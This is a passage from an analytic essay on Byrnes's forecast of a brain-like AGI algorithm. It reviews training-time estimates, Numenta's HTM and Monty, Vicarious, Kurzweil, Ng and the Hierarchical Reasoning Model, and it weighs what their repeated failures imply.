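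Byrnes considers a worst case in which a system has to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a real robot, handling objects and chatting with people, and in which experiences gathered in parallel can't be merged. At 20,000 hours, a robot that never stopped would need 2.3 years, which exceeds the two-year limit even without time for computing or repairs. If merging works, 100 robots could collect the same hours in just over eight days. Parallel experience therefore matters most when the data comes from the real world, which engineers can't speed up.

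He thinks this case is highly unlikely. He expects programmers to use videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end, and he notes that people learn to move around in virtual reality very quickly after a lifetime outside it. The machine's transition would be harder, because it would have to go from a simplified world to the real one, while a person brings a lifetime of rich physical experience to a simplified world.

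A better test is a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens that saw the same things, but one walked around while the other rode in a gondola that the first one pulled. The passenger didn't learn to guide its paws by sight or avoid a steep drop. After about two days of moving freely in a lit room, it could do both. Passive viewing evidently isn't enough on its own, but the passengers' quick recovery fits Byrnes's plan of leaving real-world training until last. The experiment is less informative about skills that take people years of practice with other people.

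Conversation is easier to speed up than when Byrnes wrote in 2021, because an LLM can stand in for a parent or teacher. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour would need about 55 words a second at 100 times human speed, which is within reach of an ordinary chatbot. At 780 times human speed, they would need about 430 words a second, which would require much faster hardware. Developers would also be training their system largely on conversation with other AI, so its understanding of people would be second-hand.

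### Retries, warning and abruptness

Byrnes thinks one or two full-length runs may be enough, because researchers can settle most choices in smaller experiments. He believes OpenAI did only one full training run of GPT-3. But by then the company had measured how language models improve with size, and nobody would have such measurements for a new algorithm. He also thinks developers could rescue a flawed run partway through. But if early learning constrains what comes later, some flaws would force them to start again.

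In two years, developers could complete about 50 two-week training runs in sequence, five runs of 140 days, or one of 440 days. With enough chips, they could do several runs at once, but then they couldn't use the results of one to design another. Long runs would therefore delay the first success and probably make it depend more on luck.

Developers would have good reason to avoid long runs. If improvements in software and hardware double training speed every *T* months, any run longer than about 1.4 *T* will finish sooner if they wait and start later. With a doubling every six months, the limit is about nine months. *The Longest Training Run* (2022) applies similar reasoning to ordinary AI and puts the limit at under three months for developers who can't upgrade their hardware during the run, and under 1.2 years for those who can. Runs have still become longer, by a factor of about 1.2 a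 year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. A new algorithm would probably improve quickly at first, so Byrnes is right that few people would start a year-long run when they could spend a few months making it faster. The argument fails if the delay comes from waiting for real-world data, because better chips don't shorten that wait.

Training time also determines how much warning the developers get. At 780 times human speed, a system would go from the abilities of a ten-year-old to those of a twenty-year-old in under five days. At 25 times, it would take nearly five months, long enough to run tests, notice something worrying and debate it. Outsiders might see none of this, because a system with a child's abilities would be much less useful than an LLM and its developers would have little reason to sell or announce it.

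A long training run would do less to make the arrival itself less abrupt. Once training ends, the developers can copy the system onto as many chips as they have, without training each copy. A system that took 440 days to train could be running in thousands of copies the next day. The extra months would help only if the developers, or someone else with access, used them to test the system while it was learning.

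## Numenta's attempts to build a cortical algorithm, 2005 to the present

All these estimates of how efficiently and quickly a brain-like system could learn assume somebody has found the cortical algorithm. Numenta, a company in Redwood City, California, has been looking for it since 2005, longer than any other company. Its co-founder Jeff Hawkins had earlier designed the PalmPilot, a popular pocket computer, and then founded a neuroscience institute.

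Hawkins explained his theory in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. He thinks the cortex is a memory that makes predictions. It stores sequences of patterns, recalls a whole sequence from a fragment, and compares its predictions with its actual input. People rarely notice these predictions until one fails, for instance when a staircase has one step fewer than they expected. On this theory, Mountcastle's repeated circuit does the same job for sight, speech and movement. In the book's subtitle, Hawkins claims that this new understanding of the brain "will lead to the creation of truly intelligent machines".

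Numenta made more specific promises in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011), a guide for programmers. It gave recognising images, understanding speech, handling objects by touch and finding one's way around as examples of things that people find easy and computers find hard. Numenta said its technology held out the promise of machines that would match or beat people at many cognitive tasks. It also said that in 2004 it had understood the principles but not how to turn them into a program, and that by 2011 it had programmed enough of the theory to be useful. Attention, feedback between areas, precise timing and movement were still missing, and Numenta expected them to fit into its existing framework.

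### How the 2010 algorithm works

Numenta released the first version of its *HTM Theory Guide* in November 2010, to replace an earlier generation of software. According to the guide, Numenta called the technology Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) and the methods inside it the "cortical learning algorithms", a name it no longer uses.

An HTM receives its input as a long row of bits, which might encode a temperature or a mouse click. The software consists of a sheet of columns with a few cells in each. Numenta considers this sheet equivalent to one layer of neurons in one area of the cortex.

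The first step, spatial pooling, turns the input into a sparse pattern. Each column connects to its own subset of the input bits. The columns with the most connections to active bits switch on and suppress the others, leaving about 2 per cent active. For example, whether a 20,000-bit input has 5,000 or 9,000 bits on, the software represents it with about 200 active columns out of 10,000. Similar inputs activate mostly the same columns, so small amounts of noise barely change the pattern.

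The second step, now usually called temporal memory, adds context. In "I ate a pear" and "I have eight pears", the words "ate" and "eight" sound the same, but a listener expects different words to follow. All the cells in a column get the same input, so the sound activates the same columns both times. The preceding words determine which cell fires in each active column. With four cells per column, 200 active columns allow 4²⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) combinations, so the same sound can have a different code in practically any number of contexts.

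These codes produce the predictions. If enough of a cell's connections lead to cells that have just fired, the cell enters a predictive state, which marks its column as likely to become active next. If the input then activates that column, only the predicting cell fires. If the input activates a column with no predicting cell, all the cells in that column fire.

Each possible connection has a "permanence" between 0 and 1, and the connection is on when its permanence is above a threshold and off when it is below. When a cell fires, the permanence of its connections to cells that were active just before rises a little, and that of its connections to silent cells falls. This rule is local, meaning each change depends only on the two cells involved, so it avoids the main objection to backpropagation as a model of the cortex. The system also learns during use, with no separate training phase.

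### A sequence learned and predicted

Suppose an HTM handles only five symbols. A activates columns 1 and 2, B activates 3 and 4, C activates 5 and 6, X activates 7 and 8, and Y activates 9 and 10. Every column has two cells, a and b. A connection works only if its permanence is above 0.5, and a cell needs two working connections to enter the predictive state.

The HTM first receives A, B, C. Nothing predicted B, so all four cells in columns 3 and 4 fire. The algorithm picks one cell in each column, 3a and 4a, and connects them to two of the cells that A had activated, 1a and 2a, with a permanence of 0.45. It connects C's cells 5a and 6a to 3a and 4a in the same way. These connections are too weak to have any effect. On the second pass, the learning rule raises their permanence to 0.55. On the third pass, A puts 3a and 4a into the predictive state, so only those two cells fire when B arrives.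 They put 5a and 6a into the predictive state, which means the HTM predicts C.

Now the HTM receives X, B, Y several times. Nothing connects X to B yet, so the algorithm picks the unused cells 3b and 4b, connects them to X's cells, and connects Y's cells to them, which gives B a second code.

| Input | Cells that fire for B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3a and 4a | C |
| X, then B | 3b and 4b | Y |
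| B with nothing before it | all four | C or Y |

If the HTM receives A, B, Y, it predicts C's columns after B, but Y's columns become active instead. The share of active columns that it failed to predict, here all of them, measures how unusual the input is. Numenta built its main commercial use of HTM on this measure.

### What HTM achieved

Numenta sold HTM mostly for anomaly detection, or spotting unusual behaviour in a data stream, such as readings from a server that is about to fail. It had also used HTM to predict where visitors to a website would click next. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015) introduced Numenta's own test for anomaly detection, which has 58 data streams with more than 350,000 records in total. A detector must judge each record as it arrives and use the same settings for every stream.

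*Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) ranked HTM first with 65.3 points, ahead of detectors from Twitter and Etsy. In one data stream, HTM found an anomaly three hours before they did. In another, only HTM detected a change that preceded a catastrophic failure.

Numenta designed both the test and the winning entry, which is a reason for caution. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) describes a critique by Singh and Olinsky, who found that the scoring gives too much credit for avoiding false alarms, so a detector can miss many anomalies and still score well. It is unclear whether this helped HTM, because its score fell to 58.6 when false alarms were penalized more heavily and rose to 69.4 when misses were.

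*Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015) compared HTM with statistical methods and several neural networks, including an LSTM, on sequence prediction with artificial and real data. HTM's accuracy was "comparable" to that of the best alternatives, and it needed no tuning for each task and kept learning as the data changed. This was a good result for a local learning rule, but the tasks were small, and within a year Google was using LSTMs for machine translation. HTM never became a serious competitor in language or vision, and nobody has used it for general problem solving.

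Few researchers outside Numenta took up hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Maltoni, 2011), an outside review, described the method as largely unknown among pattern recognition specialists. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2021) rebuilt HTM's sequence memory with more realistic neurons and biologically plausible learning rules, and the new model still learned, predicted and replayed complex sequences. So neurons could run something like HTM, but it has not yet been shown that cortical neurons do.

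### From one hierarchy to a thousand brains

By the time he published *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins had changed his theory. HTM had followed the usual view that the cortex is a hierarchy, in which low areas detect edges and higher ones combine them into objects. In the new theory, even a column in the lowest area can learn a complete object. These columns are larger than HTM's, with several hundred minicolumns and perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 neurons each. Hawkins estimates that a person has about 150,000 of them.

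One column receives signals from only a small patch of skin or retina, so it has to learn through movement. As a fingertip moves over a coffee cup, the column stores each sensation together with its location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the cup. Columns that receive signals from other fingers do the same. One column's signals may not be enough to distinguish a cup from a bowl, but the columns identify the object together by voting, which means comparing the possibilities that fit what each has sensed. The theory takes its name from the many models that columns build in parallel.

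Hawkins applies this to everything people think about, including mathematics and society. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he says he wouldn't look for a special circuit for understanding other people, because people are one more thing for the cortex to model. Byrnes assigns the social instincts to the Steering Subsystem instead. In The Jim Rutt Show episode *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins treats the common algorithm as established and the differences between areas as adjustments to add later. This overstates the evidence, since the ferret and blindness studies are compatible with some areas having built-in specialities.

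In January 2025 Numenta moved this work into a nonprofit called the Thousand Brains Project. Its director, Viviane Clay, started with a team of seven. The project publishes its code and plans, so if it found the cortical algorithm, outsiders would probably learn about it sooner than Byrnes's forecast assumes.

### Monty

The project's software is called Monty, after Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) presents it as the first implementation of the new theory. Monty's simulated sensor records the colour and depth of a small patch of a surface, at 64 by 64 pixels. From each patch, Monty calculates where the surface is, which way it faces and how it curves. To learn an object, Monty moves the sensor around and stores these measurements at their locations in three-dimensional space.

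To recognise an object, Monty starts with a large number of hypotheses about which object it is, how it is turned, and where on the object the sensor is. When the sensor moves, Monty moves the location in every hypothesis by the same amount and checks whether the next patch matches what it has stored for that location. A match raises the hypothesis's score. A surface facing the wrong way can lower the score, but a wrong colour can't, so Monty relies mainly on shape. It can also compare its two best hypotheses and look where they differ most, such as where a mug would have a handle and a soup can would not.

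Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) report the main results in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. They tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty learned each object from 14 angles and then had to identify the object and its orientation.

| Test condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Angles seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
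| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new angles | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new angles, and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty also learned quickly. After seeing each object from one angle, it identified about half of them from new angles, where guessing would get 1.3 per cent right. A vision transformer, a common kind of image-recognition network, got about 30 per cent when trained from scratch on the same views. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images identified the objects as well as Monty did, but was much worse at estimating their orientation. When the researchers taught the objects one at a time, Monty remembered nearly all of them, but the pretrained transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier ones.

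Monty succeeds at learning from few examples without forgetting, two abilities that make the cortex look superior to deep learning. But much of its advantage comes from what its designers built in. Like the game-playing program EMPA, it learns quickly because it starts with the right assumptions, which include three-dimensional space, the geometry of surfaces, and a way of updating locations when the sensor moves. In the tests, the researchers also gave it the name and true orientation of each object during training.

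Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty only with transformers, which learn poorly from a thousand images. Robotics systems would be a harder comparison, because they have long located robots by scoring many possible positions, a method that Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge is closely related to theirs. The test also simplified the task by presenting each object alone and moving the simulated sensor instantly to distant spots that Monty selected.

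Since then the project has worked mainly on extending the system. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a video review of the year's first quarter, covers better models of objects made of other objects, a prototype sensor for flat images and a link to a physics simulator, but gives no new test scores.

### Explanations for the shortfall

After more than 20 years, Numenta and its successor have not produced the machines promised in the 2011 guide. The theory may be wrong or badly incomplete, and the project's history gives some support to this. According to the guide, the missing parts would fit into HTM's framework, but adding movement took a new theory and different software. HTM was mainly a memory for sequences, which Monty lacks. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that Monty gathers the same evidence whether its sensor crosses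 a smooth part, a curve and an edge in that order or in reverse.

The project doesn't regard HTM as refuted. In *Understanding TBP vs HTM*, on the project's forum, Arun asked whether HTM could work inside the new system. Clay replied that it could, and that Numenta had built such a version a few years earlier. That version needed an extra mechanism to track the sensor's movements, and nobody actively maintains it now. She said the current modules have no component for time and that the team is working on one.

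A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation. Leadholm and colleagues calculate that training Monty took 528 million times less computation than training the pretrained transformer. That transformer needs very roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per image, which puts its total training at about 10²⁰ FLOP and Monty's at something like 10¹¹. An RTX 4090 gaming card at full speed could do Monty's training in about two thousandths of a second. Monty could be made much bigger, so it matters more whether that would improve it.

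The evidence on whether Monty scales is thin and not very encouraging. When the researchers gave it more modules, each looking at a different patch, it recognised objects in far fewer steps, but its accuracy stayed about the same. The test had 77 objects and may have been too easy to show an improvement. The computation needed to recognise an object also grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows, so it would be about 400 times greater with 30,000 objects than with 77. The team hopes to reduce this by merging models that share parts.

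The most convincing explanation, at least for HTM, is that it lacks a learning rule that scales. The success of LLMs supports Hawkins's idea that intelligence grows out of prediction. But a mistaken prediction during training changes weights throughout an LLM, including those that determine how it represents words and ideas, while in an HTM it changes only the connections between the cells involved. The step that turns HTM's inputs into sparse patterns learns which bits tend to occur together, but gets no signal about whether its patterns help with prediction. HTM can therefore memorise many sequences, but it has no good way to discover the deeper features that would let it predict new ones.

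Leadholm and colleagues defend local learning by arguing that the brain appears to work this way and that local learning prevents the forgetting they saw in the transformer. If they are right about the brain, some local rule must be able to build deep knowledge, and finding that rule may be most of the problem that HTM left unsolved.

Under Byrnes's division of the brain, even a correct copy of the cortex's algorithm might look unimpressive without a Steering Subsystem to direct what it learns. HTM had no innate drives and couldn't act, and Monty learns without rewards, so Numenta's results may be weaker evidence against its theory than they seem. However, the same argument would excuse any failed theory of the cortex, and it can't explain poor performance on tasks that need only prediction.

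The choice of problems probably also hid weaknesses. An HTM can find anomalies in a stream of server readings without understanding anything about servers, so a good score on that task was little evidence that the method would work for language. Recognising household objects is a better test of Monty, because the cortex can recognise them from any angle and earlier software did this poorly. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet dealt with objects that move or change, or with actions that alter the world. They have also tested the theory only on physical objects, although its boldest claim is that people use the same kind of reference frame to think about mathematics.

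## Other claimed breakthroughs and what repeated failure shows

Numenta has searched longest for the cortical algorithm, but others have also announced progress, sometimes with more publicity. Four cases illustrate most of the ways such claims can turn out.

### Vicarious and the distorted letters

Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and was its chief technology officer. In 2010 he and Scott Phoenix started Vicarious to build software that learns like a person by using the brain's principles. In 2013 the company announced that its program could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from machines, with success rates of up to 90 per cent. CAPTCHAs count as broken once a program can read 1 per cent of them. In the announcement, Vicarious (2013), George said that solving CAPTCHAs in a general way had required understanding how the brain does it. A board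 member, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, said the company was at the forefront of building "the first truly intelligent machines". Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, was less impressed and said he had heard as many as 50 claims to have beaten it over the previous decade, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*.

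George and his colleagues published the details in *Science* in 2017, in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Their program, the Recursive Cortical Network, contains a model of how letters produce images, and it reads an image by looking for the letters that would best explain it. It builds each letter from pieces of outline, which combine into larger pieces and then into the whole shape. It stores the outline separately from the surface, so it can still recognise an A filled with stripes. Sideways connections between neighbouring pieces keep the outline joined while the pieces shift, so the program can recognise a badly stretched letter without accepting every jumble of strokes.

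One version of Vicarious' program read 66.6 per cent of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 per cent of BotDetect's, 57.4 per cent of Yahoo's and 57.1 per cent of PayPal's. The company explained in *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) that the 90 per cent it announced in 2013 was the best result for a version tuned to a single style. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reported that people manage 87.4 per cent on reCAPTCHA and that the program had trained on only five examples of each character. A conventional network in the same study reached 89.9 per cent after 2.3 million training images, but GI-Radar, a computing newsletter, noted that its accuracy dropped severely when the letters were slightly further apart. On reading text in photographs, the Vicarious program beat deep networks with 300 times less data.

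These are good results, and the conventional network's failure on wider spacing is a fair criticism of deep learning at the time. But the program, like EMPA and Monty, learned quickly because its designers had already built in what it needed to know about outlines, surfaces and objects. Vicarious openly called this built-in structure "scaffolding", contrasted it with learning from scratch, and assumed that evolution had given the cortex something similar. If that is right, the cortex learns well partly because it starts with assumptions about the world, and Byrnes is wrong that it starts out useless.

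Deep learning also caught up on Vicarious's chosen test, reading CAPTCHAs. Google researchers reported in 2014 that an ordinary deep network could read the hardest reCAPTCHAs with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and Google soon adopted other ways of detecting machines. Vicarious became a robotics company. Intrinsic, a robotics business owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it in April 2022 for an undisclosed price, after Vicarious had raised about $250 million, according to The American Bazaar. Intrinsic announced that George would go to DeepMind with a smaller team. Vicarious had spent twelve years on its work, and nobody has extended its network from recognising letters to language or planning.

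### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for early reading machines and speech recognisers, proposed in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) that the cortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers of around 100 neurons each. The recogniser for the word "apple" gets its input from recognisers for letters, which get theirs from recognisers for strokes. Signals also run downwards. Once the recognisers for A, P, P and L have fired, the word's recogniser makes the one for E more sensitive, so it can detect even a smudged E. Kurzweil thinks that faces, jokes and abstract ideas are also patterns, recognised at higher levels.

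This is close to Hawkins's first theory. Kurzweil expressed it using the hidden Markov model, a technique he already knew from speech recognition that infers the most likely hidden causes of a sequence of observations. He offered no test score for the theory as a whole, but argued that it fitted the anatomy and that hierarchical versions of the technique had worked well for speech.

Google hired him in December 2012 as a director of engineering to work on language understanding. His team contributed to Gmail's suggested replies and to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Both were useful, but they relied on neural networks trained by backpropagation. The more accurate version of the encoder was a transformer, a design that another group at Google had published in 2017 for translation and that was not based on a theory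 of the cortex.

This is weak evidence against a cortical algorithm, because nobody seems to have built Kurzweil's 300 million recognisers and found that they fell short. It is better evidence about incentives, since Kurzweil believed in a cortical theory and had Google's resources around him, but ended up working with the methods that were already improving.

### Ng's one learning algorithm

Andrew Ng, then a computer scientist at Stanford, started from much the same idea, which Hawkins had popularised. In talks around 2010, Ng called it the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis and cited animals like Sur's ferrets, whose auditory cortex learned to see. He concluded that if the brain doesn't need separate software for seeing and hearing, engineers should stop writing it and look for one method that learns from raw data.

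His candidate was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code in which few units are active. In 2012, Ng and colleagues at Google trained a version with a billion weights on 10 million still images from YouTube, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. Although the images were unlabelled, one unit came to respond mainly to human faces and another to cats. After further training with labels, the network could sort pictures into about 22,000 categories with 15.8 per cent accuracy, 70 per cent better than the previous best.

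The field then moved away from the supposedly brain-like part of the method. Later in 2012, three researchers in Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on labelled images by ordinary backpropagation, using two gaming graphics cards. Ng went on to run AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, where his group applied large networks to speech. In his 2017 online course, he said, roughly, that deep learning doesn't have a whole lot to do with the brain.

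Ng was half right. One family of methods did take over vision, speech and language, but it came out of engineering and nobody derived it from the cortex. This counts against the view that neuroscience is the only way to a general learning algorithm. The Toronto result is a partial precedent for Byrnes's forecast, because a tiny group with gaming graphics cards and a neglected method overturned a field in one go. But it was only one field, and getting from there to systems that write software took another decade, a great many people and very large data centres.

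### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The newest case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) from Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a network with 27 million weights scored 40.3 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training from random weights on about 1,000 examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger LLM trained on a large amount of human text, scored 34.5 per cent. Posts about the paper got more than 4 million views.

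HRM consists of two small transformers running at different speeds, modelled on the idea that higher cortical areas work more slowly than lower ones. The fast network updates its state a couple of times with the puzzle as input. The slow network then updates once using the fast one's result, which gives the fast one a fresh starting point. After two such cycles, the software converts the slow network's state into an answer. It then feeds both states back in and repeats the round, up to 16 times. During training, it measures the error and adjusts the weights after every round, not only at the end.

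Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex. After training, activity in HRM's slow network varied along about three times as many independent directions as activity in its fast one. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. They called this evidence correlational. They were less careful with Sudoku, where they described near-perfect accuracy alongside the figure of 1,000 examples, although that accuracy came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports in *Less is More* that HRM solved 55 per cent of the hard puzzles when trained on 1,000.

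ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, then tested HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which the testers found impressive for its size, and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Next, they changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change to HRM | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace both networks with one ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
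| Allow a second round of refinement instead of one round only | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the 400 puzzles used in the test, without 560 others | Falls from 41 to 31 per cent |

The two-speed hierarchy, the part of HRM that came from neuroscience, contributed little to its performance, and the repeated refinement contributed a lot. Most of the rest came from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles. This was legitimate because the answers stayed hidden, but it meant that HRM learned individual puzzles more than it learned a general way to solve them. It identifies each puzzle by a code number and can't attempt one whose number it didn't see in training.

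Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the biological analogy. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one network with two layers and 7 million weights, and it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. After training on 1,000 examples, it solved 87 per cent of hard Sudokus, compared with 82 per cent when she gave it separate fast and slow networks. The paper won ARC Prize's first paper award for 2025. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a recurrent transformer with no hierarchy slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. They also intervened on HRM's two states and found that the slow state held the developing solution in Sudoku, but in mazes the fast state carried most of the path until the last step, which does not fit a fixed division between planner and worker.

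In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended HRM from puzzles to language, training a version with a billion weights. Training took 46 hours and about $1,472 of rented computing. The model scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Open models with two to seven times as many weights, trained with roughly 100 to 400 times as much computation, score in the same range. A plain transformer with a billion weights, trained on the same kind of data in the same way, scored 53.2 per cent, and no rival design with the same computing budget scored above 56.7. The hierarchy seems to help with language by a few points.

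Most of the improvement came from other changes. The researchers trained all the versions on questions with answers. Measuring errors only on the answers, with a matching change in how the network reads the question, raised the plain transformer's score from 40.6 to 53.2 per cent. Larger LLMs had also written some of the training text, and the quoted price excludes the cost of training those LLMs. The 40 billion tokens are still about 200 times as many as a person hears and reads by adulthood. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the model's public description, describes the model as a starting point rather than an assistant, and as weak at programming because its training included no code.

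### What the cases share

Three of the four produced a striking result on a narrow test, and people were enthusiastic because they treated the test as a measure of intelligence. Kurzweil offered no such result. None of the four led to a system that could work on any problem it was given. HRM-Text came closest, and it is a decent small language model.

The cortical idea was also rarely what made the system work. Vicarious's program relied heavily on what its designers already knew about letters. Ng's network got its results from scale. HRM got most of its score from refinement and from training on the test puzzles. Researchers can check for this by removing the supposedly brain-like part, keeping everything else, and running the test again. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* didn't report such a comparison, and when outsiders ran one, it largely settled the argument. Anyone who announces a cortical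 algorithm in future should expect the same check, and the announcement will mean little until it has been done.

The cases differ most in how easily outsiders could check them. Vicarious waited four years to explain its method. Sapient released its code with the paper, and ARC Prize published its analysis the same summer. If somebody published a real cortical algorithm with its code, other laboratories could confirm it within months, and could also copy it. If they announced it without explaining the method, the public would have one more unverified claim, and von Ahn's reaction would be reasonable.

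### "Somebody would have found it by now"

One objection to abrupt AGI is that many people have looked for a better learning algorithm, with an enormous reward for finding one, so a simple one would probably have been found already. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has argued that AI progress will be fairly continuous. On this view, big jumps are rare because people who stand to make money build a bad version of a technology before a good one.

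Byrnes concedes that it is unusual for a very profitable technology to appear suddenly when it could have appeared years earlier, but he offers some exceptions. People had wheels and heavy luggage for a very long time before anyone sold many suitcases with wheels. The "torpedo" baseball bat, which moves some of the wood from the tip to the part that usually meets the ball, became famous only in 2025, although baseball had employed physicists for years. Bitcoin was assembled from cryptographic parts that had existed for years. He says nuclear chain reactions are "arguably" another exception.

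The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook obvious things, but hardly anybody was looking for a better suitcase, while thousands of clever people and, lately, billions of dollars have gone into the search for better learning algorithms. Byrnes's other example, causal inference, is a better comparison. It is the study of when data can show that one thing causes another. Able statisticians were confused about this important problem for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. But the framework didn't make anybody rich overnight, and researchers in many fields took years to adopt it.

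Byrnes also asked in 2025 why nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize. He answered that a proof must be hard to find but need not be complicated, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

He thinks his best reply is the cortex itself, whose existence proves that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing is left to find, but it doesn't show that a small group could find the algorithm. The record of failure bears on whether the algorithm is simple enough for that.

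### How much failure should lower the odds

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a compact cortical algorithm exists, and that if it does, researchers have a 20 per cent chance of finding it in any given decade. Out of 200 possible worlds, the algorithm would exist in 100. Four decades of searching would fail in about 41 of those (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41) and in all 100 worlds where it doesn't exist. After four decades of failure, the chance that the algorithm exists would therefore be 41 in 141, or about 29 per cent.

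In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *q* the chance of success per decade and *n* the number of failed decades, then

probability after failure = *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

The table gives the result after four failed decades.

| Starting probability that a compact algorithm exists | 5% chance per decade | 20% chance per decade | 50% chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
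| 20% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 29% | 6% |
| 90% | 88% | 79% | 36% |

The assumed chance of discovery per decade matters about as much as the starting belief. People who think any competent group would have found a simple algorithm are in the right-hand column, where repeated failure greatly lowers the probability that one exists. Byrnes thinks such an algorithm can be simple and still very hard to find, which puts him in the left-hand column, where failure barely lowers it. The two sides can therefore agree on the history of failed attempts but disagree about what it means. Someone who gives the 5 per cent and 50 per cent columns equal weight would go from 50 to about 30 per cent. Most of that 30 per cent would be the possibility that the algorithm exists and is hard to find.

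The calculation also treats every decade alike, although early attempts had less chance of success. The first decade starts in 1986, when backpropagation became widely known. The Cray-2, among the fastest computers of the time, ran at about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s and would have needed some 1.7 million years to perform the 10²³ FLOP that Byrnes allows for one human lifetime. Somebody who had guessed the right algorithm then would have got a toy result and probably given up. Backpropagation itself looked unremarkable for most of the next 25 years, until there were enough data and fast enough chips. If the chance of success was 2 per cent in the first decade, then 5, 10 and 20 per cent in the next three, four decades of failure would lower the 50 per cent only to 40.

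A lack of computing power explains fewer of the early failures than it might seem to. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person and learns most of what it needs in a couple of months. On the same assumptions, simulating those months would take around 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a modest cluster in 2006 could have done in about a week. A program that learned to see, explore and find food as well as a mouse would have drawn wide attention. So the failures of Numenta's and Vicarious's era are nearly as informative as recent ones, unless the first version of the algorithm is bound to be thousands of times less efficient than the brain.

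There are also fewer independent failures than there seem to be. George came from Numenta, Ng took up an idea that Hawkins had made popular, and Kurzweil's hierarchy closely resembles Hawkins's. These attempts all assumed that the cortex is mainly a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, and if that is wrong, they would all have failed for the same reason. Together they amount to perhaps one and a half independent attempts, and HRM is another. Counting each company and each book as a separate test of the cortical algorithm would overstate the evidence against it.

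### Failure and suddenness

This arithmetic doesn't bear on claim 5, that little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. Repeated failure is evidence about how hard the algorithm is to find, but not about how much research would remain after finding it. If an algorithm that led abruptly to superintelligence and one that led there gradually were equally hard to find, forty years of failure would lower the odds of both by the same factor and leave their relative odds unchanged.

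Repeated failure could be evidence that brain-like AGI would arrive abruptly. If half-right versions of the algorithm worked half as well, the record should contain a series of brain-inspired systems, each more general than the last, and it mostly doesn't. This is what we would expect if the algorithm does nothing useful until all its parts are in place, but also if no such algorithm exists. The language version of HRM might be an early member of the missing series, but its advantage is only a few points on a multiple-choice test, and the design would have to keep that advantage at ten or a hundred times the size to justify this reading.

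## Whether the last step would be sudden

We can't infer from forty years of failed searches how much work would follow a successful one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that the step from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He reads the *AI 2027* scenario as requiring millions of person-years for the same step, at least 30,000 times as many.

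How sudden the last step would be depends largely on what counts as "impressive". Byrnes's examples include helping with AI research, opening up large new markets, or simply being visibly intelligent. He also expects a new method to get little attention until it does things that LLMs can't, so the threshold rises as LLMs improve. A brain-like system that beat GPT-6 Astra at useful work would already be very capable, and the gap between it and superintelligence might well be short, but partly because the threshold had risen. Byrnes accepts that most of the work would come before a system became impressive.

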